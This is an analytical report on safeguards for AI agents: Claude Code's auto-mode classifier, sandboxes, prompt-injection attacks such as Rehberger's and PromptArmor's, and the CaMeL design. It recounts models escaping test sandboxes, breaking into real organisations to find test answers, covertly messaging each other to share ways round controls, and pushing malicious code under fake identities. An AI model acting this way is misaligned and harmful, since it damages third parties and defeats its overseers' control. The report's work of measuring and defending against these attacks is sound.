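A developer could instead leave the dangerous material out of the training data. A jailbreak can extract much less about a technique the model never learned. This would be especially valuable for open-weight models, where users can remove every other safeguard. The UK AI Security Institute wrote in 2025 that early evidence suggested this could prevent harmful abilities while keeping useful ones, but that nobody yet knew how precise or effective it could be. In October 2026 the institute reported that filtering the training data of open-weight protein models was effective and selective, but that further training might weaken the protection.

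A vaccine developer needs much of the same knowledge about a virus as a weapon-maker would, so filtering training data broadly makes the model worse at medicine and other legitimate science, while filtering it narrowly leaves in more dangerous information. A capable model might also work out missing facts from general biology, or read them in a document that the user supplies. The developer also has to decide before training what to remove. Restoring that knowledge later, or removing something the filter missed, requires more training, whereas a classifier can be updated in days.

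Restricting access comes closest to a hard limit, because software can check whether an account is on a list but can't decide whether a paragraph is dangerous. A company could offer its strongest biology model only to laboratories it has vetted, and everyone else's requests would fail however they were worded. The safeguard would then depend on the quality of the vetting, and stolen passwords or dishonest employees could still defeat it. Students, independent researchers and small laboratories without the right credentials would lose a useful tool, and the company would have to collect and protect a lot of information about those it admits.

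Restrictions also become less useful as other models catch up. In 2026 the institute found that the leading open-weight models matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. If biology follows a similar pattern, a filter or access list on the best model would give governments and laboratories months to prepare. The institute has also tested whether coding agents can rebuild specialised biological tools from limited published information. If they can, people could get around a tool's access list by having an agent rebuild the tool.

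## Claude Code's automatic approval of commands

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, runs on a developer's own computer, where it can edit files, run commands and use the network. At first it could read files freely but had to ask the user before each riskier step, so in principle nothing dangerous could happen without a person's consent. Users approved about 93% of the requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a March 2026 engineering post. By August the figure was 97%.

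Most commands are harmless, so even a perfectly attentive user would approve nearly all of them, and a high approval rate does not by itself show carelessness. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) provides better evidence from an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each tester's session, the company running the study replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

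The testers were not working on their own code, so they had less to lose than a developer at work. They also knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful. Either way, the decline over a session fits what Anthropic calls approval fatigue, in which people who see many requests stop reading them. Human review had become a weak probabilistic safeguard, and it seems to have weakened further with use. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks switched off.

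### How auto mode decides

Auto mode, which Anthropic introduced in March 2026, gives most of these decisions to a classifier. The agent can read files and edit the project's own files without a check, because developers can review and undo such edits. Most other actions, including shell commands, go to the classifier. It is a language model whose written instructions list more than 20 kinds of action to block, such as deleting cloud storage in bulk or searching for passwords. The classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no judgement that errs towards blocking, then reasons at length only about the actions it flagged.

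The classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they can't sway the classifier toward approving an action. It also removes the contents of files and web pages, where prompt injections arrive. Probes like those in Anthropic's injection tests scan that material instead and warn the agent. The drawback is that the classifier has to judge a command without access to what the agent has just read.

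When the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually finds another way to proceed. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

Users can also write fixed rules that forbid certain commands or always require approval for them, and Claude Code applies these rules before the classifier. The rules are deterministic, but a rule about one command does not cover a different command with the same effect. Anthropic has since added "hard denies", which are actions the classifier should never approve, such as sending secrets to outsiders. Hard denies are not absolute, because they still depend on a model to recognise that an action is forbidden.

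### What the error rates measure

Anthropic ran the classifier on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions, and it blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. A developer whose agent takes 500 harmless actions a day would have about two blocked by mistake, and the agent could work around most of these blocks. The share of dangerous actions that the classifier missed varied more between tests.

| Dangerous actions tested | Published | Missed |
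|---|---|---|
| 52 real cases in which Claude went beyond what the user wanted | March 2026 | 17% |
| 1,000 invented attempts to send data outside | March 2026 | 5.7% |
| The dangerous commands shown to the 1,053 testers | August 2026 | 11% |
| Invented attacks by Apollo Research, a safety company, after improvements | August 2026 | 7% |

These figures don't form a trend, because each test used different actions. The 17% is the most relevant to everyday accidents, but it comes from only nine misses, so the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of those misses, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the classifier's instructions, but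 the drawbacks of every version it tried outweighed the benefits.

In Apollo's test, the classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic gave it more information, such as whether a code repository was public. On a set of attacks that Anthropic never saw, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught.

The miss rate applies only to dangerous actions that the agent attempts. If one action in 10,000 is dangerous and users together run five million actions a day, there would be 500 dangerous attempts a day. At a 17% miss rate, the classifier would let through 85 of them, whereas reviewers as inattentive as the paid testers would let through about 430. Auto mode's default rules also cover searching for other credentials, so the classifier would probably have stopped the agent that deleted PocketOS's database.

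Adding a tired human to the classifier would help very little. The classifier missed 116 of the testers' 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers refused only six of those. If the two made mistakes independently, the testers would have refused about 16. Together they would have caught 89.6% of the dangerous commands, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and the comparison covers only flagged sessions.

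None of these rates accounts for an agent that keeps trying. If each reworded version of a blocked command had an independent 17% chance of approval, at least one of three versions would be approved 43% of the time. Anthropic instructs the agent to look for a safer route instead of working round a block, but agents do not always follow such instructions. Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* cites a September 2026 benchmark in which agents faced 50 tasks that each required an action a monitor had forbidden. Within three attempts, some models got round the monitor on up to 88% of the tasks. The benchmark did not test auto mode, and ordinary work seldom requires a forbidden action, so the figure for Claude Code is probably much lower.

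### A test with no successful attacks

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, to measure how well auto mode resists prompt injection. Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios ten times each, without showing them to Anthropic beforehand. A successful attack would have caused irreversible harm outside the test, such as financial fraud or the theft of private data. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. With a similar automatic review switched on, 5.83% of attempts succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

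By the rule of three, 720 independent trials without a success would put the success rate below about 0.4%. But the trials were ten runs of each of 72 scenarios, and runs of the same scenario are not independent. Counting only the distinct scenarios gives a bound of about 4%. Neither bound applies to attacks unlike those in the test.

The result is also weak evidence of how much protection auto mode adds, because the attacks rarely succeeded against these models even without it. With all permission checks off and no other safeguards, attacks on the latest Claude models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average. If that average covers the same three models, it amounts to about two successes in 2,160 attempts, which auto mode reduced to none. Trajectory Labs had developed the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and did not adapt them to auto mode.

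The day after Anthropic published the results, Willison (2026) agreed that auto mode was better than asking people to approve everything. But he noted that it had missed 11% of dangerous commands, and he wanted independent confirmation of the injection results. He also wondered how any version of auto mode could detect that a routine-looking setup command runs a malicious software package.

### Rehberger's attack

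On 26 August the security researcher Johann Rehberger, who blogs as wunderwuzzi, published a related attack in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*. He asked Claude Code, running Opus 5 in auto mode, to summarise a web page that he controlled. In 10 of 15 runs, the agent ran his code on the computer. He tried three variants of the attack five times each, and they succeeded three, three and four times.

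The page made an unsafe action look like the natural way to finish the summary, without ever telling the agent to do anything malicious. The agent recognised one danger and rightly refused it, but the alternative it chose led it to run the attacker's code. Willison (2026) later accepted a reader's point that this is not a classic prompt injection, because the model does not follow planted instructions, and called it a "confused environment" attack. Training a model to ignore instructions in web pages may therefore do little to prevent it.

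The classifier had little chance of catching the attack either. Cornelißen (2026), in *0,00 Prozent im Test, 80 Prozent im Angriff*, explains that the commands it received looked harmless and the malicious code was in a file it never saw. In a few runs Claude noticed what had happened and tried to stop the malicious program, but auto mode blocked the command to kill it, which looks destructive out of context.

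Three successes in five runs are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 15% to 95%. They do show that the rate for this attack is not close to zero, since an attack with a 4% success rate would do that well less than once in a thousand such tests. This result doesn't contradict the commissioned test, which did not include Rehberger's attack. Cornelißen also reports that two weeks earlier another researcher, veganmosfet, had got Claude Code to run untrusted code in six of ten trials by a completely different method.

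*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested the underlying weakness more systematically. The same clean-up command can delete temporary files in one project and all the source code in another, depending on a file it uses. The researchers built 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking command runs a tool that secretly destroys something. With six existing approval systems, the harm occurred in 35% to 94% of the tasks. Auto mode was one of the six, but the researchers had replaced its classifier with an OpenAI model, so the result does not measure Anthropic's product.

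Wu and colleagues' system runs each command in an isolated copy of the project and shows a second model what changed. If that model rejects the changes, the system restores the earlier state. This reduced the share of tasks that ended in harm to 7.8%, and it blocked only 1% of otherwise identical tasks in which the tool was harmless. The safeguard is still probabilistic, because a model makes the decision. Wu and colleagues also switched off outside network access, because restoring files cannot undo a leak.

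### Anthropic's reply and the new default

Rehberger reported his attack to Anthropic, which told him that auto mode was working as designed. The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* quotes his paraphrase of Anthropic's description of auto mode as "a convenience feature backed by a best-effort classifier". On this view, the security boundary is isolation enforced by the operating system, together with limits on network access. In May, Anthropic had likewise called auto mode one layer of defence inside a sandbox, not a substitute for one.

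Rehberger considers this hard to reconcile with publicising a 0.00% success rate. Crosley thinks the reply was honest but that Anthropic should not have marketed the number as a property of the product. That seems right, because a reader who sees only the 0.00% figure could easily conclude that the sandbox is unnecessary. In early September Anthropic removed several kinds of action from automatic approval, including attempts to get round network limits. Anthropic does not claim in the release notes that this change would have stopped Rehberger.

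The disagreement has mattered more since 14 August, when auto mode became the default for new sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) reports that by November it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan. In March Anthropic had recommended auto mode mainly to people who would otherwise skip all checks, and admitted that it was arguably a step backwards for people who carefully reviewed every action. The new default also applies to careful reviewers who have not chosen another setting, and to new users who may not know they have a choice.

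The change probably reduces accidents for most people. In the experiment, the classifier missed 11% of dangerous commands and the testers missed 86%, so an agent would have to attempt about eight times as many dangerous actions before auto mode let more through than the testers did. Agents run for longer when nobody has to approve each step, but an eightfold increase in dangerous actions for the same user seems unlikely.

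The default gives criminals a larger and more uniform target, since an attack they perfect in private on their own copy may now work on many more users. Auto mode also relies heavily on what the user says. When *Ajar* (2026) placed instructions in the user's own message, auto mode allowed every action in the test. Users often want this, but it offers little protection to someone who pastes in a prompt from a stranger.

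Auto mode therefore seems adequate for a developer working on code with good backups, on a machine that holds no valuable secrets. If the classifier occasionally misses a harmful command, the developer loses some time. Anthropic still recommends that users review the agent's actions when it makes important changes to live systems. Such reviews are more likely to work if they are rare. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented before starting work, compared with 3% of individual requests, which suggests that people pay attention when the question is worth reading. A company could use the fixed rules to require approval for a few dangerous commands and leave the rest to the classifier.

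An agent that reads unfamiliar web pages on a computer holding customer data or cloud passwords needs more than this, because one successful attack could expose them permanently. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, auto mode and the sandbox for shell commands work independently, so a session that starts in auto mode may not have the sandbox, which Anthropic calls the real boundary.

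## Sandboxes and network limits: what they stopped and how they failed

Auto mode's classifier assesses whether a command is safe, while a sandbox only enforces limits. A sandbox's protection therefore depends on which limits people set and how well they build them.

### How the limits work

Anthropic's *Sandboxing*, the documentation for Claude Code's sandbox, describes limits on file changes and network access. Commands can change files only in the project folder and its subfolders. The operating system enforces this, so it also applies to any program a command starts. Network traffic goes through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that passes on requests to approved addresses and holds back the rest.

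The file and network limits depend on each other. A hijacked agent with unrestricted network access could send out any private key it could read, and one with unrestricted file access could alter system files to give itself network access.

A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own operating system, running inside a real one. It contains only what its owner has shared with it, so nobody has to list the files an agent mustn't touch. Developers can also keep passwords and access tokens outside the agent's environment, which PocketOS had not done, and give the agent a temporary token with narrow permissions.

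### What isolation costs

In its May 2026 post, Anthropic compared the arrangements in three of its products, including Claude Cowork, an agent for general office work.

| Product | Where the agent's code runs | What the code can reach | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| claude.ai | In a container (an isolated compartment) on Anthropic's servers, discarded after each session | Nothing on the user's computer | No lasting workspace and no access to the user's own files |
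| Claude Code | On the user's computer, in a sandbox | Most files to read, the project folder to change | The user has to judge requests for exceptions |
| Claude Cowork | In a virtual machine on the user's computer | Folders the user has shared | Slower to start, and hidden from the company's security software |

Anthropic based the strength of the isolation on what users could be expected to check. A developer can usually read a shell command and see what it would delete, but an office worker often can't, so Anthropic gave Cowork a boundary that doesn't depend on the user understanding commands.

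Putting Claude Code in a sandbox cut permission prompts by 84%, because commands that stayed inside the boundary no longer needed approval. This figure doesn't measure how much harm the sandbox prevented, but fewer prompts may help with safety too, since testers in Anthropic's later experiment refused dangerous commands less often as they received more requests.

Cowork's stronger isolation caused practical problems. At first the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, so the product was unusable if the machine failed to start. Anthropic moved the agent's main program outside and kept only the code that the agent executes inside the virtual machine. Anthropic says this change made little difference to security. Companies also complained that their monitoring software could not track activity inside the virtual machine. Anthropic now lets administrators retrieve logs afterwards, which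 is less useful than live monitoring.

The virtual machine also doesn't protect the files in the shared folder, which a hijacked agent could still damage. Users can reduce that risk by sharing the folder as read-only, or by allowing changes but not deletions.

### A harmful instruction from the real user

In February 2026 a researcher testing Anthropic's defences emailed an employee what looked like an ordinary request for help, with a prompt to paste into Claude Code. The prompt told Claude, among routine setup steps, to read a file of cloud credentials and send the contents to an outside address. The employee ran it. Anthropic reports that Claude sent out the credentials in 24 of 25 repeat runs.

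With 25 runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 80% to almost 100%. Training has made Claude much better at ignoring instructions that strangers plant in web pages, but these instructions came from the user. Anthropic's model-level defences check for departures from what the user wants, and there were none. Anthropic adds that a human contractor given the same script would have done the same.

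A developer could tell a classifier to block any attempt to send credentials out, no matter who asks, and auto mode now has a rule like this. But the classifier would still have to recognise the credentials, and agents often have good reasons to send them, such as logging in to a service. A network block doesn't depend on this judgement, because a request fails whenever the attacker's address isn't on the approved list. Similarly, if Claude can't read the file, it can't send the credentials.

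This is the strongest argument for hard limits, but it applies only to limits that the user can't waive. By default, Claude Code's sandbox lets commands read most files on the computer, so the credentials would have been readable unless someone had listed that file as forbidden. Claude Code asks the user for permission before connecting to an unfamiliar address, and someone who has just pasted in an attacker's prompt may well approve it. An employer can prevent this with a setting that refuses unlisted addresses without asking.

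Other defaults favour convenience too. If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code shows a warning and runs commands without it. If the sandbox blocks a command, the agent can ask to run it outside. Administrators can switch off both behaviours, but only if they know about them.

### Data that left through an approved address

Cowork has to contact Anthropic's servers to work, so its network rule allowed their address. That address also accepts file uploads to any Anthropic customer's account. In January 2026 the security company PromptArmor showed how an attacker could use this. A document in the user's shared folder contained hidden instructions and an access key to the attacker's account. Claude followed the instructions and used the key to upload the user's files to that account. The proxy let the files through because their destination was on the approved list.

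Security Boulevard's *Vulnerability in Anthropic’s Claude Code Shows Up in Cowork* (2026) reports that the same weakness first became known in Claude Code in October 2025. PromptArmor said that Anthropic had acknowledged it but not fixed it. The Decoder reports that the attack worked on Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most capable model, as well as on the much weaker Haiku.

Anthropic eventually fixed this with a proxy that checks the account as well as the destination. It passes a request to Anthropic's servers only if the request carries the token issued to that Cowork session, so it rejects requests that use the attacker's key. Anthropic concluded that approving an address means approving everything an agent can do there. A company that allows github.com so its agent can download code may also have allowed the agent to publish the company's code. Claude Code's standard proxy does not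 decrypt traffic, so it can't distinguish a download from an upload.

If an agent has permission to email a supplier, a network limit can't distinguish the file the user meant to send from a confidential one, even if it checks the account. Making that distinction requires rules on how data flows inside the agent.

### Code that ran before the user had agreed

When a developer opens an unfamiliar project, Claude Code prompts them to confirm that they trust the folder. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outside researchers reported three flaws that let a project run code before the developer had answered. In the simplest case, the project's settings listed a command to run automatically, and Claude Code read those settings at startup, before showing the prompt. Opening a stranger's project just to review it was therefore enough to run the stranger's code.

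Training could not have helped, because the code ran before the model received any text. The security company Check Point, which found flaws of this type, warned that an attacker could also steal a developer's Anthropic key and use it to read or delete a team's shared files.

Anthropic fixed the flaws by making Claude Code wait for the user's answer before it reads a project's settings. Users with automatic updates received the fix. *CVE-2025-59536* (2025), an entry in the vulnerability database of INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates one of the flaws 8.7 out of 10 for severity.

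The order of steps matters for file limits too. A shared folder can contain a link to a file elsewhere on the computer. If the software checks the link's location before following it, it will approve a file outside the folder. The written rule, "only files in this folder", would be correct whether the software checked before or after following the link.

Anthropic noticed that the standard components in its products had held, while the parts it had written itself had failed. That is a good reason to prefer software that attackers have been testing for years. Such software can still fail, as OpenAI found in July 2026 when its models broke through an outside supplier's product.

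### Cyber evaluations that reached real systems

Before releasing a model, developers measure how well it can hack by having it attack simulated networks, usually with misuse filters switched off. In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that models in such tests had broken into real organisations' systems. Meta later reported a similar case.

*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes models that reached the internet without having to break through any barrier. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration at an outside testing partner had left it open. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which a model had broken into a real organisation's systems, affecting three organisations in all. In the most serious incident, a model obtained credentials and reached a database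 with several hundred rows of live data. In another, a model published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed.

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, which would look excellent on most safety tests. But many of the runs may have had no open connection, so this rate probably understates how often models attack real systems when they can reach them. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, which had happened in January.

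According to OpenAI (2026), its test environment gave the models no direct internet access, only a connection to an internal service for installing software packages. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that service and used it to get online. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and could read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's own systems.

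Anthropic's case shows that people can misconfigure isolation and not notice for months, but it provides little evidence about how well a properly closed sandbox would have held. In OpenAI's case, engineers had tested the sandbox, but models that kept searching still got past it.

The agents kept searching partly because many of the tasks were too hard. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the test's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. The agents were supposed to work separately but found a way to leave messages for one another, and 93% of the tasks they discussed were among those 198. They also used the messages to share ways round the controls.

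The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a third kind of incident the same month, during a hacking test in which it had deliberately given agents internet access. In 10 of 122 runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. One agent used fake identities to press a software maintainer to accept malicious code, but the maintainer refused. None of the agents tried to break out of the sandbox, which protected AISI's own systems as intended but was not designed to protect the rest of the internet.

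### What "deterministic" does and does not promise

A control that gives the same verdict every time prevents a harm only if its rule covers that harm, the software applies the rule correctly, and someone has switched it on. Cowork's network rule checked the destination but not the account, Claude Code's trust prompt appeared too late, and Anthropic's testing partner had left the internet connection open.

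A sandbox applies its rules consistently, so a gap in them usually works at the first attempt for anyone who knows about it. By comparison, someone who knows that a model refuses a request 99% of the time still has to keep trying. Suppose one agent run in 100,000 finds a gap in a sandbox. Over 100,000 independent runs, the chance that at least one finds it is about 63%. If the agents can share what they learn, nearly every later run could use the gap, and the earlier rate of one in 100,000 would no longer indicate the risk.

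Testers therefore learn little more from a thousand blocked requests to the same forbidden address than from one. To learn more, they have to look for different routes out, and a more capable model is likely to find more of them. A sandbox that contained last year's model may not contain this year's, even if the sandbox is unchanged. Anthropic reports that Claude models have escaped a sandbox to finish a task for the user.

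Developers can prepare for this by making sure one flaw is not enough to break the isolation. Cowork's virtual machine has six main isolation mechanisms. Two of them work from outside the virtual machine, so they would still apply if the agent gained full control inside it.

### Repairing a rule and retraining a model

Once engineers understand a gap in a rule, they can usually close it completely. After Anthropic changed the order of startup steps, no wording in a project's settings could bring back that flaw. The engineers could explain why the repair worked, and switching to a new model would not undo it.

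Anthropic's findings about the models' behaviour were much less definite. In July it described its incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' training, because the models kept saying they believed they were in a simulation. In September it withdrew that reading and concluded that the models had dismissed strong evidence that the systems were real and had been reckless in pursuing their task.

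It then built a simulated version of the incident with the malicious package. Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic could not find a single cause in Mythos 5's training and could only suggest that changes in training explained the improvement. The 30% is hard to interpret because the newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behave better because of training or because they notice the test.

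An internal research model at Anthropic stopped its attack when it recognised that the target was real. In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, written for the security company Sophos in July, McKerchar found it encouraging that the more advanced models behaved better. Anthropic's later work weakens that evidence, because the same model usually continued the attack when researchers restarted it from earlier points in the run.

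Changes to behaviour that take less work can still make a large difference. OpenAI found that running its models with ChatGPT's usual system prompt and surrounding software could reduce their tendency to attack infrastructure during the test by a factor of more than 100. If the original rate were 10%, it would fall below 0.1%, or one attack in 1,000 runs. Even that rate would be too high to leave the internet connection open during a test that developers run thousands of times.

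Hard limits are easier to repair than trained behaviour, but the repairs don't always come quickly or last. Cowork launched in January 2026 with the same approved-address weakness that became known in Claude Code three months earlier. OpenAI rebuilt its package service in early July after the agents' activity caused an outage, but its timeline lists the rebuilt service on 8 July and shows the agents back on the internet by a different route that same day.

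Both companies have since fixed the individual faults and changed how they build isolation. OpenAI is separating its systems so that one compromised service does not by itself open a path to the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that the company had largely relied on the configuration of the test environment alone. The company now asks testers to block internet access by default, keep access keys outside the sandbox and check the configuration before every evaluation. It also asks them to have the model try to escape beforehand, ideally inside a second sandbox and under close supervision.

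Anthropic also checked whether its other safeguards would have caught the three incidents it disclosed in July. Claude Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers would have blocked all three, and auto mode's classifier two. A monitor that reads models' reasoning after the event would have missed the malicious package, because Mythos 5's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing was real. Blocking internet access would have stopped the upload regardless of that reasoning.

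## CaMeL: fixing an agent's permitted actions before it reads untrusted text

CaMeL is a design for AI agents that controls how data flows inside them, which network limits can't do. It sets which actions the agent may take before the agent reads anything an attacker could have written, and it tracks where each piece of data came from. Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published it in March 2025 in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*.

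### The lesson of SQL injection

Many websites keep their data in databases that take commands in a language called SQL. Early sites often built these commands by inserting a visitor's text into a template, such as "find the orders of the customer named ...". A visitor who typed a name followed by more SQL could make the database run the added SQL and list every customer's orders.

Developers could screen for suspicious text, but an attacker needed only one wording that the filter missed. Prepared statements fixed this, as Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* (2026) explains. The developer writes the command in advance, with gaps for the visitor's text, and the database treats whatever fills a gap as data, even if it looks like a command.

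Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection because both come from mixing trusted instructions with untrusted text. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) uses the comparison to argue against relying on filters that catch 99% of attacks. If developers had protected databases with methods that failed 1% of the time, he argues, attackers would have broken into their systems within moments. This argument is much weaker when the concern is accidents rather than attacks.

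David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warns against comparing prompt injection too closely to SQL injection in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. He points out that a database handles commands and data differently, so developers can enforce the separation, but a language model processes both as one stream of text. Training can make the model favour the user's instructions, but he thinks there is a good chance that developers will never fix prompt injection as completely as SQL injection.

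He prefers to compare the model to a "confused deputy", a program tricked into using its authority on behalf of someone who has none. Developers should use safeguards that don't depend on the model to limit what it can do, and he cites the CaMeL paper as one of the first major publications on how to do this. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, he suggests that it may be a poor use for a language model.

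The comparison therefore holds for the cause of the problem, but not for where to fix it. CaMeL puts the separation in the software around the model, which remains as easy to confuse as before.

### How CaMeL works

CaMeL builds on *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023), which suggested splitting an assistant into two models. A privileged model plans the work and uses the tools but never receives untrusted text, while a quarantined model reads that text but has no tools. The privileged model refers to the quarantined model's results by label, such as "email summary 1".

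Debenedetti and colleagues found a gap in this design. Suppose the quarantined model has to find Bob's address in some meeting notes. Text planted in the notes can make it return an attacker's address, and the assistant will then send Bob's document there. CaMeL keeps the two models and adds a way to track data:

1. The privileged model receives the user's request and a description of the tools, and writes a short program in a restricted version of Python.
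2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools. The privileged model doesn't see what the tools return.
3. When the program needs something from untrusted text, the interpreter asks the quarantined model, which must answer in a set format, such as an email address.
4. The interpreter tags every value with its source and with who may read it. A value derived from others inherits their tags.
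5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short function that someone has written for that tool. The policy looks at the call and the tags, and allows or denies it.

For example, suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob the report he wants, according to his latest email. The privileged model might write this program:

```
email   = get_latest_email(sender="Bob")
name    = ask_quarantined("Which report does Bob want?", email)
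address = ask_quarantined("Where should it go?", email)
report  = get_file(name)
send_email(recipient=address, attachment=report)
```

An attacker has broken into Bob's account and written the email. If the email also contains an instruction to forward the payroll file to a stranger, the assistant won't follow it, because the program has no line that sends a second file. Even if the quarantined model is fully deceived, it can only fill in a report name and an address.

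A better attack would be to claim that Bob is travelling and wants the report sent to a new address, which is really the stranger's. The program does include a line that sends the report, and the quarantined model returns the stranger's address. But the interpreter has tagged that address as coming from the email and the report as readable only by colleagues, so the policy denies the call or requires the user to approve it.

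The policy would do the same if Bob really were travelling. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's proof covers cases like this, where the agent can't tell an honest request from a false one. CaMeL can't either, so it treats both as unsafe. The user could avoid the problem by typing the new address in the original request, which CaMeL treats as trusted.

### Results on AgentDojo

Researchers usually test CaMeL on AgentDojo, which simulates an office, a bank, a travel service and the messaging program Slack. *AgentDojo* (2024) introduced 97 ordinary tasks and 629 tests that combine a task with an attack, and a later version has 949 of these tests.

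Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, could not fully reproduce CaMeL's results with GPT-4o, so they compared the published figures with their own run of GPT-4o without a defence. Others have since run CaMeL with newer models. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, used only the bank tasks. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, ran all 97 tasks without attacks, and *SecureClaw* (2026) reports a full run of an adapted version.

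| Run | Tasks solved with CaMeL | Tasks solved by the system compared | Successful attacks on CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published results, GPT-4o | 53.6% | 83.0% (no defence) | 0% |
| Nikolaou and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 50.5% | 52.6% (CaMeLoT) | not tested |
| Garby and colleagues, bank tasks, GPT-5.2 | 37.5% | 66.7% (CaMeL without policies) | 0 of 231 |
| SecureClaw | 29.9% | 60.8% (SecureClaw) | 0 of 629 |

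CaMeL stopped every attack in these runs but completed only about 30% to 54% of the ordinary tasks. When attacks were present, it completed 54.5% of its tasks, while the undefended GPT-4o completed 50% and obeyed 58% of the attacks. But few people face an attack in every message, so most users would notice the lost tasks more than the added protection.

CaMeL also uses more computing. In Bhagwatkar and colleagues' table, the median task used 3,643 input tokens (pieces of text) and 585 output tokens, compared with 2,004 and 271 without a defence. These are about 1.8 and 2.2 times as many, although the paper's text gives 2.82 and 2.73. Average input and output were 3.6 and 6.1 times as high as without a defence, because some tasks needed far more tokens than the median.

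In Garby and colleagues' runs with two different models, switching on the policies cut the number of bank tasks solved from 66 to 36, out of 96 attempts. Successful attacks fell from five in 622 completed runs to none in 588. Judged by the average, that is a very bad trade-off, since it gives up almost half the work to stop 0.8% of attacks. But an attacker who learned which tasks left an opening would aim at those tasks, and this is the 1% that Willison has in mind.

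A much weaker kind of defence can also bring the attack success rate on AgentDojo to zero. Bhagwatkar and colleagues had a second model rewrite all tool output to remove suspicious text. No attack in their main GPT-4o test succeeded, and the agent still completed 74% of its tasks. They then attacked this defence with new text. In one case, the second model removed an obvious decoy but kept a request labelled as coming from a verified user, and the agent obeyed it. In another, they wrote the instruction in Braille characters, and the second model translated it into English.

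CaMeL's score is no longer perfect on newer attacks. *The Devil is in the Context*, from November 2026, reports that 2.5% of its newly written attacks succeeded against CaMeL, compared with 7.5% for PromptArmor, a filter based on a language model. CaMeL completed 27.5% of the tasks and PromptArmor 90%. The paper's percentages are all multiples of 2.5, which suggests 40 cases. If so, one attack succeeded against CaMeL and three against PromptArmor, far too few to rank the two defences on security.

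### What the guarantee covers

The case for CaMeL rests more on its structure than on these scores. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls CaMeL's central property *control-flow integrity*. The privileged model writes a program that fixes every action the agent could take. Untrusted text can influence which branches the agent follows and what values it uses, but CaMeL guarantees that, even in the worst case, the text can't add an action that the program doesn't contain.

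How much the guarantee rules out depends on the program. One of the bank tasks tells the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. In Garby and colleagues' runs without policies, the privileged model wrote a program with a branch for every tool and let the file determine which branch ran. The guarantee held but gave no protection, because the program let an attacker who controlled the file choose any action.

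In 97 of the 144 combinations of bank task and attack, the attack needs an action that an ordinary program for the task would not include. The fixed program normally stops these attacks without any policy. In the other 47, the program already includes the action the attacker needs, such as a payment, and only a policy on the data can help.

Such policies cannot prevent some of these cases. If a user asks an agent to pay the bill in a file, and an attacker has replaced the bill, the agent pays the attacker. CaMeL's designers exclude this from the attacks they aim to prevent. The agent has done what the user asked, and a human assistant with no reason to doubt the bill would have done the same.

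CaMeL also does not protect users from false information. When a user asks for a summary of a web page, the quarantined model writes it, and text planted in the page can make the summary wrong. A user who reads that a dangerous product has excellent reviews may come to harm even if the agent misuses no tool. A prepared statement has the same limitation, since it stops a visitor's text from becoming a command but still allows a false name to be stored.

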